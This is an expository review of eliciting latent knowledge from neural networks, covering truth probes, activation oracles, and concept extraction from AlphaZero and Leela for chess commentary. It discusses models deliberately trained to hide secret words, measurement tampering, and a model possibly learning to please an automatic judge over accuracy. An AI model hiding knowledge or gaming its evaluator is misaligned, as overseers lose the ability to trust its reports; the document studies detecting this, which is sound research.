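The best method scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap between them. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. So in these models, information about the correct answer usually remained accessible even when the output was wrong.

Probes on middle layers usually matched the truth, but those on later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong output. The best probe recovered 76% of the gap when the researchers had trained the language models by adjusting a small set of added weights, and 69% when they had adjusted all the weights.

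Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect unreliable answers without determining what was true. They recorded the pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and measured how far new cases departed from it. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. In the vault, people could use a detector like this to recognize when not to trust the video, but not to find the diamond.

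These results favour the optimists, but the experiments did not test the hardest part of the problem. The probes had to distinguish the truth from the model's own false output, not from a person's false belief. The labels were also only "true" or "false", on questions that people understand, so a probe could succeed without translating an unfamiliar concept.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the camera problem. According to Mallen and colleagues, its methods have to predict an outcome after training only on cases where the measurements are accurate. The benchmark paper lists training a policy and measuring success more directly as future work.

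Harris and colleagues tried to use a model's ability to simulate its evaluator. Their language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how easily the prompt said the imaginary evaluator was swayed. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a case absent from training.

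The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. Three of the nine training runs did not produce the improvement. The method could help with the vault only if a model could simulate an evaluator who understood more than any person, but the ideal evaluator for one-digit sums needs no knowledge that people lack.

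### Reporters that answer in English

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer English questions about another model's activations. This makes them closer to the vault's reporter than probes, which only return a score. One test in *Activation Oracles* (2025) used language models that had learned facts about invented people. The oracle recovered some of these facts, such as a person's favourite food, from the activations on a prompt that contained only the person's name. But the models themselves answered open questions about the facts with over 80% accuracy and did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so it is unclear how firmly they had learned what the oracle was supposed to report.

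Secret words provide a more controlled test. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to describe a secret word without saying it. Methods that examined the model's internal workings recovered the word, but methods that used only its outputs did too. The test therefore does not show that access to the activations was necessary.

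Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested whether an oracle improves when it is trained on the model it will examine. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a language model, to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on the copies' activations. For copies that gave hints and were trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different hidden word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a copy with the same hidden word named it only 35% of the time. The differences were smaller for copies trained to refuse questions about the word.

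Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. They may have failed because the word's trace was present throughout training, whatever the question, so it never helped them choose an answer. This failure differs from simulating a human, but it would be just as dangerous in the vault. If every training example came from a vault with the same hidden fault, a reporter might learn to leave that fault out of its answers.

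## Naming AlphaZero's chess concepts

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human concept in its network must have arisen from the game. One group of researchers searched the network for concepts that chess players already have names for, such as king safety. Another searched for concepts without names and taught them to grandmasters. A third group used a language model to turn named concepts from a similar network into commentary.

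### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network receives the current position and the seven before it. It outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The search explores possible continuations, using the probabilities to select moves and the values to evaluate the resulting positions.

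AlphaZero trains by playing games against itself, running 800 simulated continuations before each move. The network then learns to predict which moves the search preferred and how the game ended. As the network improves, the search becomes stronger and produces better games to learn from. AlphaZero began with random weights and became stronger than any human player. The main part of its network has 20 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers, or 256 for every square of the board.

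### Probing for concepts that have names

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to find out which human concepts these numbers encode. They defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates a position by combining hand-written scores for material (the pieces each side has), king safety, mobility, threats and other features. They also wrote 116 concepts themselves, including pins, forks and features of the pawn structure.

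For each concept, they looked for the weights w and the constant b that minimize

mean of (w·z + b − c)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

where z is a layer's activation and c is the value of the concept in that position. The second term penalizes every weight that is not zero, so the probe relies on only a small share of the 16,384 numbers. Without this penalty, a probe with so many weights could fit accidents in its training data, which consisted of at most 100,000 positions from human games. The researchers tested each probe on 30,000 other positions.

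For concepts with a range of values, the score is the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer of many versions of the network, saved during a training run of 1,000,000 steps. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw position, the untrained network's activations and random targets. Probes trained on random targets scored zero everywhere. Any increase in a concept's score during training therefore has to come from what the network learned.

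The trained network encoded many of the concepts in a form that a linear probe could read. For Stockfish's total score, r² was above 0.75 after ten layers, meaning the probe explained more than three quarters of the variance. Most probes improved over the first ten layers and then levelled off, but the probe for whether the opponent could deliver checkmate in one move kept improving throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself, and not only the search, looks at least one move ahead.

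Other concepts became harder to read in later layers. The scores for threats and material imbalance peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. The network may use this information in further calculations and then discard it, or store it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. A translator that reads only the last layer could therefore fail to mention a threat that the network had used in its calculations. A few concepts, many of them about pawns, scored near zero in every layer.

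### When the concepts appear in training

Many concepts became readable at about 32,000 training steps, or 3% of the way through the run. The probe for Stockfish's total score began to improve after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000.

McGrath and colleagues also examined how concepts relate to the network's judgement of who is winning. They fitted a model that predicts AlphaZero's value v from six of Stockfish's scores:

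v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. The model is a surrogate, like the decision trees fitted to rescue agents, because it uses the network's output and not its activations. Material began to matter at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. Space, meaning the area of the board a player controls, appeared late and had a small weight. In a version that used only the numbers of pieces, after 128,000 steps the weights approached the piece values that beginners learn.

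Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, described the same order based on 100 random games from each pairing of saved versions, before he had seen the other results. In his view, the version from 16,000 training steps lost games because it evaluated material crudely. The version from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 mainly because it evaluated king safety better, and by 128,000 steps the network had become much better at judging which attacks would succeed.

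A second training run from different random weights produced very similar results, with the same concepts becoming readable at similar layers and points in training. The game and the training method therefore seem to influence these concepts more than chance does. The probes would probably not work on another network, because each network encodes concepts in an arbitrary way.

### What the probe scores leave open

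McGrath and colleagues point out that no particular value of r² separates concepts that the network represents from those it does not. The probe itself can cause a low score. For example, if the network marks the square of any queen that can be captured, a sparse probe may give weight only to the squares where queens are usually in danger and miss the same signal elsewhere. A score can also be low because the concept involves judgement. If the network represents every threat but weighs threats differently from Stockfish, the probe's predictions will be poor.

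A high score is also ambiguous, because the probe may have detected something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Separating the two by changing the position is difficult in chess. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, which changes two concepts at once. Editing the network's activations directly may produce a combination that never occurs in play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, therefore describe their results as correlations, not evidence of causes.

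The probe's largest errors show how a familiar name can be slightly wrong. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off, there were 12 in which it predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish gave. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such captures because Stockfish's search plays them out before applying the formula. AlphaZero's network cannot rely on this, so its evaluation has to take the capture into account. Labelling this part of the network "Stockfish's score" would therefore be right in most positions but badly wrong in the middle of a queen exchange.

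### Finding concepts that have no names

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but people lack. Because people lack these concepts, nobody could define them for a probe beforehand. The paper defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. It assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, called a concept vector, and that a chess plan usually serves at least one concept.

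The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it could expect to score about 0.61 points per game against the weaker one, counting a draw as half a point. Selecting positions this way favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues reasoned that some concept must distinguish them. To find it, they recorded the activation z⁺ₜ at each step t of the preferred line and the activation z⁻ₜ at the same step of a rejected line. They then looked for the vector v that solves

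minimize Σ|vᵢ| subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. Minimizing the sum of the weights keeps the vector sparse, which corresponds to leaving out irrelevant information. This is a convex optimization problem, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. As stated, the constraints allow a vector of zeros, so a working version must rule that out, for instance by requiring a minimum difference between the lines.

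Suppose each activation has only three numbers and the minimum difference is 1. At the first step, the preferred line gives (4, 2, 1) and the rejected line gives (2, 3, 1), so the difference is (2, −1, 0). At the second step, the difference is (2, 0, 2). The vector (0.5, 0, 0) gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 at both steps, and no vector with a smaller sum of absolute weights satisfies both constraints. The first number is therefore enough to tell the lines apart, and the method would give the other two zero weight.

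For plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. They discarded a pair if the search rated its two lines about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also added rejected lines that branched off at later steps, since each one rules out more vectors that fit by accident.

They tested the method on concepts that already had labels. In the layer they used most, the constraints held for 99% of new examples of concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening the vectors for strategic themes in the network's activations could also improve its choice of moves in puzzles on the same theme. This provides some causal evidence for these labelled concepts, of the kind that McGrath and colleagues lacked.

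### Selecting concepts that are teachable and new

Most of the resulting vectors were of little use, because they either represented ideas people already knew or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first tested whether a concept could help another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the test positions. They selected prototypes, positions where the concept vector separates the preferred line from the rejected ones, and trained the student on some of them to imitate the final version's move probabilities. They then compared the two networks' moves on the rest.

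Any practice could have improved the student, so the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned much more from the prototypes. The test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For those that remained, going through a small set of prototypes 50 times brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of self-play training.

The next filter was for novelty. The researchers collected the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. From each set, they calculated basis vectors, the building blocks whose weighted sums make up the activations. The novelty of a concept vector v is then

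novelty = (error when rebuilding v from human games) − (error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games)

Each error is the squared distance between v and the closest weighted sum of the first k building blocks. A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every k the researchers tried. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

AlphaZero's games also produced a wider range of activations than human games. In the layer the researchers used most, activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. In the raw input, human games varied in slightly more directions than AlphaZero's (730 against 728), so the difference did not come from more varied positions.

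The novelty test shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, and a strong player can know an idea that rarely comes up in games. One of the selected concepts involved using a bishop move to provoke a weakening pawn move, an idea that Schut and colleagues acknowledge is familiar in human play. They thought the new element might be how AlphaZero combined it with a queen sacrifice several moves later.

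### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom are among the world's strongest players. Each of them studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage:

1. The grandmaster chose a move in each puzzle and explained the choice.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of the lines it had calculated.
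3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. The paper gives the scores without names.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the percentages are based on few puzzles. Three players attempted 12 puzzles before studying and 12 after. The fourth attempted 16 each time and solved only one more after studying. Together, the four went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52.

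The researchers also did not compare the grandmasters with players who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, although they had made this kind of comparison for the student network. The grandmasters may have learned a specific concept, or they may have learned more generally to expect the kind of move AlphaZero makes. Schut and colleagues note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, which could also have affected the scores. The results are encouraging but do not establish that the grandmasters acquired the concepts in the vectors.

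One success involved the concept with the bishop move. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put the bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first placed it on another square to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the natural one. In one continuation, the weakness left by the pawn lets White sacrifice the queen. After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called the move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

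Another concept involved using a space advantage while having fewer pieces or pawns than the opponent. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying but missed its move in another afterwards. The grandmaster rejected the correct pawn move because Black could reply with a rook move to try to keep the extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply leaves the rook badly placed, and White keeps advancing the pawn. The grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but played something else, perhaps because they trusted more familiar strategies.

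### Why they used puzzles instead of words

Schut and colleagues write that communicating new concepts requires a common language between people and AI, but that puzzles let them bypass this need. They relied on the grandmasters to see what the puzzles had in common. This conveyed the concepts without anyone translating the vectors into sentences.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) explain that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. They describe one concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In the example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. The description is accurate,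 but someone who had read only that would be unlikely to find the move, because it does not explain when slow regrouping is better than attacking.

Puzzles preserve more of this detail, but a reader has to be a strong enough player to generalize from four examples, and nobody can check directly what that reader has learned. A reader can dispute a sentence such as "White plans to regroup on the other side", but a collection of puzzles leaves the claim unstated. Puzzles also take time, and each grandmaster managed only three or four concepts, so puzzles would be impractical for someone who has to monitor an agent while it acts.

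The grandmasters in the study explained AlphaZero's moves in their own terms, for instance by saying that a queen move stopped an enemy knight and protected a pawn. These explanations are probably sound chess analysis, but they may not match what the network computed.

The researchers also graphed the statistical links between the new vectors and named concepts. The bishop concept had strong links to space and recapturing pieces, and the concept that the grandmaster failed to learn had a positive link to rook activity and a negative one to king safety. These graphs are the closest the study comes to translating the vectors themselves. A graph could support a sentence like "this plan uses active rooks and accepts a less safe king", but the sentence would omit any part of the concept that has no existing name.

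### Turning named concepts into commentary

With named concepts, the step to sentences is easier. In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) used concept vectors to help GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write commentary on chess moves. They took the vectors from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source network modelled on AlphaZero. Their method has four steps:

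1. Score 200,000 positions for each concept with Stockfish 8. Keep the 5% with the highest scores and the 5% with the lowest.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell these two groups apart using the activations of Leela's last layer before its outputs. The direction that separates the groups is the concept vector.
3. Measure the concept in the positions before and after a move by multiplying the vector with each activation. The concepts that change most are the most important for explaining the move.
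4. Give the language model the names of these concepts, a chess engine's evaluation, a list of the pieces under attack and some examples, and have it write a comment.

The classifiers were right 91% of the time on average across 21 concepts. The one for space perfectly distinguished positions with much space from those with little, but the one for White's queens was right only 74% of the time. The researchers had discarded the middle 90% of positions, so these figures cover only extreme cases. The vectors may be less reliable in positions where a concept is neither very strong nor very weak.

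In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. Given only the engine's evaluation, GPT-4o wrongly described the move as a threat to capture a rook. The full method ranked pawns, Black's passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) and White's king safety as the most important concepts, and produced a comment explaining that the queen supported a passed pawn's advance.

Five experienced players rated comments on 50 moves without knowing which method would come next. The scores below run from 0 to 1. The forum comments are the ones people originally wrote about the moves, and the older network learned from similar comments.

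| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Clarity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on a chess forum | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Older network | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o with engine | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o with engine and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

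Adding concepts raised correctness from 0.43 to 0.60, about the same as the score for people. The older network's comments were correct slightly more often, but they were short and contained little information. The raters agreed moderately on correctness and much less on the other qualities.

The improvement was mainly in simple errors. References to illegal moves or non-existent pieces fell from 28% to 20%, and mistakes about immediate advantages fell from 40% to 26%. Mistakes about long-term advantages went from 26% to 28%. Some of the improvement may come from the list of attacked pieces, which Kim and colleagues describe only as part of the full method.

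How much Leela's network contributed to the comments is also unclear. Stockfish's formulas defined the concepts, and the researchers did not test GPT-4o with Stockfish's own concept scores, which they acknowledge would be more accurate. They prefer to extract concepts from the network because it may contain knowledge beyond human understanding and the concepts could help trace its faults. The commentary experiment tested neither advantage, since all 21 concepts came from a human-written program.

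The comments also do not explain Leela's choices. The moves came from games between people on a forum, and the concept scores measure how Leela's activations changed after someone else's move. Even if Leela had chosen the move, a large change in the king safety score would not show that king safety was the reason. The language model receives only the concept's name, so it has to generate the reason itself.

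### Checking commentary one claim at a time

Kim and colleagues also built GCC-Eval, a cheaper, automatic way to judge commentary. It prompts a GPT model to rate a comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. For relevance and completeness, the prompt also includes a chess engine's analysis. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a 60% probability of 4 and a 40% chance of 5 would give 4.4. The scores had correlations of 0.40 to 0.56 with the human ratings, higher than those of measures based on word overlap.

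The judge did not rate correctness, and it seems to have overrated fluent text. People scored plain GPT-4o 0.49 for relevance, slightly below the forum comments' 0.52. On the same 0-to-1 scale, GCC-Eval gave GPT-4o 0.79 and the forum comments 0.51.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined this weakness directly. Their August 2026 study introduces ACT-Eval, which splits commentary into separate claims and checks each with chess tools. One of their examples is the claim that moving the queen to e4 centralizes it, attacks a bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file. The evaluation proceeds as follows:

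1. A language model breaks the claim into its three parts.
2. A judge, GPT-5.4, checks the parts with more than 15 tools that can look up pieces, list attacks, play out moves and call the Stockfish engine. The queen does move to the centre, but it does not attack b4, and a pawn blocks the e-file. Because some parts are false, the whole claim counts as false.
3. The judge compares the commentary with a list of ideas from expert annotations and counts how many of them it covers.

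GCC-Eval gave one fluent comment an average of 4.9 out of 5 for relevance and completeness, although two of its three main factual claims were wrong and it covered none of the experts' key ideas. To see how common this was, Hebbar and colleagues scored 500 comments with both GCC-Eval and ACT-Eval. ACT-Eval rated at least half of the checkable parts false in 264 of them. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of these 264 comments at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, and 25.0% at least 4 for completeness.

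ACT-Eval checks whether a statement is true of the board, not whether it is faithful to the network that chose the move. This kind of check can catch facts invented by a translator of activations, but it would accept any true remark a good commentator might make, even if the remark didn't reflect the activations.

Hebbar and colleagues used it to test six language models on 325 moves. They let four of the models use chess tools while they wrote. In the table, the figures before each arrow are without tools and those after it are with tools.

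| Model | False parts of claims | Expert ideas covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 60.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.4% | 30.1% → 57.2% |

The other two models, small versions of Qwen3 without tools, got 44.1% and 55.5% of the checkable parts wrong. Tools also helped models recognize bad moves. GPT-5.4's F1 score for detecting them rose from 12.5 to 97.6 with tools, largely because it could consult Stockfish's evaluation.

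These error rates may be too low. Four strong amateur players checked 50 of the judge's decisions. Individual players agreed with 83% to 94% of its decisions that a claim was false, but with only 14% to 57% of its decisions that a claim was true. All four players were confident that 29 claims were false, and the judge missed 21% of these with its tools and 48% without them.

The tools removed many false statements about pieces and legal moves, but the remaining errors were mostly about tactics, such as overlooking a defence. With tools, GPT-5.4 made fewer than half as many factual errors but covered no more of the experts' ideas. A language model can therefore get most facts about a position right and still leave out the reason a strong player would give for the move.

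## LLAMIA: measuring what is lost when a chess network's state is put into text

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the names of a few concepts from Leela Chess Zero, so it received nothing else from the network's activations. Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, tried to measure this kind of loss. They trained two versions of a language model that can consult Leela. LLAMIA receives Leela's activations, while LLAMIA-Verb receives only a short text about Leela's output. They call the difference in performance the verbalization debt. The results support the conclusion that this particular text leaves out a great deal, which is narrower than the paper's claim that the debt arises because the activations encode features that "cannot be translated to text faithfully".

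### What researchers have found in Leela's activations

The Leela networks in these studies are transformers, which keep a separate vector for each part of the input, here each of the 64 squares, and pass information between the vectors through components called attention heads. The network scores a move from the final vectors of just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it reaches. One version achieved a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess without the tree search that Leela normally uses.

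Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs that Leela considers later moves. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers overwrote the activations of one square at a time with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, overwriting the destination of White's second move (h4 in this puzzle) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the square where the two positions differed, the most important other square had an average effect of 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. A simple probe also predicted White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy. Leela solved all of these puzzles and a weaker network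 did not, so Leela may not look ahead in every position.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker traces of moves as far ahead as the player's own fourth move, and signs that the network considers more than one line of play. In short puzzles where the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, disrupting a single attention head lowered the log odds of the right move by 0.73, more than disrupting any other head. Cruz could not determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

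Leela can also find the right move but play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced them with a quiet move. When the researchers steered the network away from its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A sentence such as "Leela has found the knight sacrifice" could therefore describe the activations accurately and still mislead a reader about Leela's next move.

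Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke down the computation of a larger Leela network, BT4, into thousands of features that are each active on only a few squares. In one position, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, but BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and gave a pawn capture 35.8%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook protects. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, as if a rook protected that square, the checkmate's probability fell to 9.3%. Another feature detects White's own pawns. When they switched it off for a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the checkmate, the probability rose to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 had overestimated the importance of defence.

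Some of these features are easy to name. *Chessformer* (2026) reports features for forks and pins that are most active on the squares involved in the tactic. Others are harder, and Lin and colleagues found that language models struggled to label BT4's features reliably, even when given the position and the active squares. LLAMIA avoids this problem by giving its language model the activations directly, so nobody has to label the features.

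### The bridge between the two networks

LLAMIA combines BT4 with Qwen3, an open language model, in versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (4B, 8B and 14B). A language model converts each word or part of a word, called a token, into a vector before processing it. LLAMIA's bridge produces vectors of the same length that do not stand for any word:

1. Leela processes a position, and the bridge takes an activation of 1,024 numbers from layer 14 of 15.
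2. A small three-layer network converts this activation into 32 vectors. For the 14B model, each vector has 5,120 numbers.
3. The 32 vectors fill 32 places in the language model's input, next to the words of the question.
4. The language model can reason in words, try a move on the board and ask for Leela's state in the new position.

QUEEN uses the same idea to read a chess network.

The 32 vectors contain 163,840 numbers but no more information than the 1,024 they came from. Those 1,024 may be a condensed version of the layer, because BT4 keeps 1,024 numbers for each square, or 65,536 for the whole board. Harini and colleagues do not explain how they combine these into one vector.

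### Two stages of training

The first stage trains only the bridge, using data from 5 million positions on Lichess. The language model receives the 32 vectors with a question, such as which move is best, and has to give Leela's answer. The error passes back through the language model without changing it and adjusts the bridge, which learns to produce vectors the language model can already interpret. Some questions ask for a brief description of the position. One example answer mentions an exposed white king and an extra pawn, as a person looking at the board might.

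In the second stage, the bridge and the language model learn together by reinforcement learning on about 850,000 examples. The algorithm, DAPO, has the language model answer each prompt eight times and gives each answer a reward R. It then calculates each answer's advantage:

A = (R − average reward of the eight answers) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, an answer with a reward of 0.8 has an advantage of 1.5, so training makes its words more likely. Training makes the words of any answer with a negative advantage less likely. The model also learns when to query Leela, because its queries are part of the answer.

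Leela stays frozen in both stages, so the questions cannot put information into it. Das and colleagues' stop-gradient has the same effect. But the questions do affect the bridge, which learns to pass on whatever helps earn a reward.

### The text version and the six tasks

LLAMIA-Verb uses the same language model, Leela network, rewards and reinforcement learning as LLAMIA, but has no bridge. When it consults Leela, it receives about 150 tokens of text listing the top moves with their probabilities and values. LLAMIA receives this text as well as the 32 vectors.

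Harini and colleagues compared the two on six tasks:

- **Ordinary games:** predict the move that a player of a given rating chose.
- **Unusual games:** do the same for grandmasters, players short of time and opponents of very different strengths.
- **Puzzle difficulty:** rank puzzles by how hard people found them.
- **Puzzle interest:** rank puzzles by how much Lichess users liked them.
- **Move explanations:** explain why a player made a move.
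- **Game commentary:** narrate a whole game.

All scores in the table are out of 100. The first two rows give the percentage of moves predicted correctly. The puzzle scores are rank correlations, where 100 means the same order as the human data and 0 means no relation to it. The explanation score measures word overlap with human comments, and the commentary score is a rating by GPT-4o. The last column is for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which received Leela's output as text without further training.

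| Task | LLAMIA-Verb 4B | LLAMIA-Verb 14B | LLAMIA 4B | LLAMIA 14B | GPT-5.1 with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 41 | 45 | 50 | 53 | 45 |
| Unusual games | 34 | 39 | 43 | 49 | 40 |
| Puzzle difficulty | 38 | 45 | 58 | 71 | 48 |
| Puzzle interest | 5 | 8 | 38 | 52 | 10 |
| Move explanations | 25.7 | 33.2 | 36.0 | 45.8 | 37.5 |
| Game commentary | 23 | 40 | 52 | 75 | 55 |

The smallest LLAMIA, with 4 billion parameters, did better on every task than the largest LLAMIA-Verb, with 14 billion. The difference was greatest for puzzle interest, where LLAMIA scored 38 and LLAMIA-Verb scored 8. When both models grew from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, the gap between them widened on five of the six tasks and narrowed only from 9 points to 8 in ordinary games.

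The gap in reward also widened during reinforcement learning, reaching a factor of two to three by the end. This stage added more to the gap on some tasks than on others. Before reinforcement learning, the 14B versions already scored 48 and 7 for puzzle interest, so that gap grew only from 41 points to 44. For commentary it grew from 26 points to 35. Harini and colleagues attribute this to LLAMIA learning to try out a move, consult Leela again and compare the two states.

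The exact scores are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For LLAMIA 14B, other tables give 57 for unusual games, 67 for puzzle difficulty and 50.3 for explanations. LLAMIA scores higher than LLAMIA-Verb whichever figures are right.

### What the control experiments rule out

LLAMIA's advantage depends on information from Leela, not just on having 32 extra vectors to compute with. Harini and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the vectors with vectors from other positions and retraining the model. With 8 of the 32 replaced, the score for puzzle interest fell from 52 to 38 and the score for commentary fell from 75 to 63. In another control, the vectors came from a network that encodes chess positions but does not choose moves, and the model scored 8 for interest and 29 for commentary.

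LLAMIA also did almost as well without the text. A version that received only the 32 vectors scored 0 to 2 points lower on each task. Even four vectors were enough for a commentary score of 58, compared with 40 for LLAMIA-Verb. The bridge therefore gives the language model much information that the standard text does not.

Better wording of the same facts does not explain the difference. The researchers put Leela's evaluation, preferred line and best alternative into a fixed template, which scored 31 for commentary. The score rose to 39 when GPT-5 rewrote the text in more natural language, without any further information from Leela's activations.

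A control probe, a small network trained directly on BT4's activations, predicted only 14% of human moves in ordinary games, and its rankings of puzzle interest had a slightly negative correlation with people's. Harini and colleagues conclude that such human judgments cannot be decoded directly from this layer, but the poor results may be partly due to the probe itself. Stockfish matched 39% of the human moves by choosing strong ones, and BT4's last layer turns the same activations into strong moves. A probe that had recovered BT4's preferred move should therefore have scored well above 14%.

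### What readers gained from the commentary

Human judges need to check the commentary scores because GPT-4o's ratings were both the training reward and the final score. A model trained this way may learn to write whatever GPT-4o rates highly. Hebbar and colleagues found that a similar automatic judge gave high marks to fluent chess comments full of false claims.

Harini and colleagues recruited 14 club players rated at least 1700 and kept the 12 who were good at telling human play from computer play. For each of 15 positions, these players compared a comment from LLAMIA with one from LLAMIA-Verb. They preferred LLAMIA's in 72.2% of the 180 judgments and had no preference in 10%. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated LLAMIA's comments 4.3 for accuracy, compared with 3.2 for LLAMIA-Verb's, and 4.2 for insight, compared with 2.5. The 1.1-point difference in accuracy is large on a five-point scale,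 though Harini and colleagues describe the two systems as comparable in accuracy.

The players also read a comment from one system at a time and estimated which side was winning and by how much. In simple positions, their estimates correlated with Stockfish's evaluation at 0.82 after reading LLAMIA's comments and 0.79 after reading LLAMIA-Verb's. In complex positions, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, compared with 0.15 for players who read no comment. This is better evidence than a preference because it shows that LLAMIA's comments helped people judge positions. But it does not test whether they could predict Leela's moves, and a comment that only stated who was winning could have produced much of the benefit.

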